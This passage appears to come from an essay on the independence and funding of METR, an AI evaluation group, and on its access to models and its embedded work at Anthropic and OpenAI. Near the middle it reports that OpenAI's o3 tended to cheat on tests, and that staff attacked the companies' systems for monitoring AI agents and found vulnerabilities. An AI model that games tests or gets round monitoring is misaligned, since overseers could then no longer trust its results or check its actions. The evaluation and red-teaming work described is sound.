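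In related discussions, METR's staff tried to correct the idea that METR officially oversaw all the AI companies and would raise the alarm if something was wrong. They thought the companies' reluctance to share access and information limited this kind of work more than METR's own capacity did. A representative of Anthropic argued that no outside organisation could yet do a proper audit. Another participant replied that Anthropic could help change this by giving METR models before release, improving its access and letting it publish its findings.

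This suggests that replacing Open Philanthropy's money would not have been enough to make METR independent of the companies, since it would still have needed their cooperation. The critic's point about the donors remains unanswered.

Gyges makes a broader case, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would require anyone who had lived with or dated people at the audited company to withdraw.

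A more varied group of donors wouldn't remove personal ties to the AI companies. The people who know how to test these models have often worked at the companies, as Barnes had, or have friends there.

Gyges also reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, and that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded the programme. Gyges suggests the money was probably meant for METR from the start, but admits this is a guess. RAND and METR were already partners on a project called Canary, which is a simpler explanation for RAND's choice. Either way, part of METR's money came indirectly from a funder whose main donors had invested in Anthropic.

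### What money couldn't buy

Donors could pay for engineers, but the team needed access to unreleased models, which only the AI companies could provide. METR's list of model evaluations shows how much it depended on that access. After the GPT-4 and Claude tests of March 2023, the next entry is a report on OpenAI's GPT-4o in August 2024, almost 17 months later. The team's first earmarked grants arrived during that gap, and it did other work, but it published no new evaluation of a particular company's model.

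The list has 15 entries, and METR marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. METR also sometimes tests other models without the developer's help, but only after release, when a bad result can no longer prevent the release.

Companies can also limit the time for a test. METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR complained publicly about the short deadline. METR thought the models might have done better if it had put more effort into drawing out their abilities. The deadline made the measurement less reliable, but METR still published its finding that o3 tended to cheat on tests.

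In some cases, a company has had to approve the team's report. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. No donor is known to have had that power over the team's work.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which private information it could disclose, METR wrote the public version.

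The clearest example of a company limiting what METR could publish came in November 2026, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers can see METR's conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

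There is also evidence that access improves METR's criticism. To review a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, METR read five passages missing from the public version, along with a draft of the company's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

METR has published weaknesses it found inside both companies. In March 2026, it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, according to METR, one of its employees and a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. These reports count against the idea that METR simply protects its hosts, although a company could have agreed to them because it wanted to fix the problems.

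### A wider group of donors since 2024

METR now has far more donors than ARC Evals had in 2023. In October 2024 it announced a grant through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. The grant paid for Canary, the project with RAND. METR calls the grant its first "institutional-scale" funding, so it evidently doesn't count the earlier grants to ARC or the money ARC passed on.

Tallinn has continued to give through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Since 2025, much of his support has come as matching pledges, which METR receives only if it raises money elsewhere.

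| Round | Grant to METR | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $204,000 | None |
| 2025 | $120,000 | $428,000 |
| 2026 | $775,000 | $1,426,000 |

Tallinn gave more than half of the earmarked money in 2023. Even if METR receives the full 2026 pledge, his $2.2 million for that round equals only about 3 percent of the $71 million in commitments METR raised in the six months to August 2026. METR could now lose his support without much difficulty.

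Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder in the 2026 round. He contributed to many of the same organisations, including Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models, but he did not contribute to METR.

The donors METR names today include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. Coefficient Giving isn't on the list. Some of these donors also have ties to AI companies. Schmidt Sciences gives away money from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jane Street has invested in Anthropic. But METR relies less on any one donor than it did in 2023.

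METR also gets money from governments. The British government's AI Security Institute funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law. METR advises the office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. This income doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill, although METR now advises a regulator of the companies it relies on for access.

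AI companies' fortunes may matter more to donors in future. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links the next wave of AI safety funding, estimated at $40 billion a year, to two companies' stock market listings. METR's ban on gifts from employees will keep out some of this money, but not donations from investors, which could shrink if a damaging report lowered the price of their shares.

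### METR inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR much the same access as its own employees have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work. METR publishes the results, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive information.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses payment, which helps it meet the financial part of this standard. The operational part is harder to meet for evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers.

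Dario Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. The essay also expresses doubt that an organisation with about 35 employees could keep track of a company with thousands. More donations could help METR keep track of the company, but only a law or a binding contract could secure its access.

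On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. METR's first task is to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.

METR's rule against compensation means that donors, not the companies, should be paying for its work at both. Control over publication at OpenAI is more complicated. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and delays before publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's more detailed description of its own terms, which may differ from METR's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including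 evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it breaks a promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements instead limit each organisation to particular questions and materials. Other AI safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).
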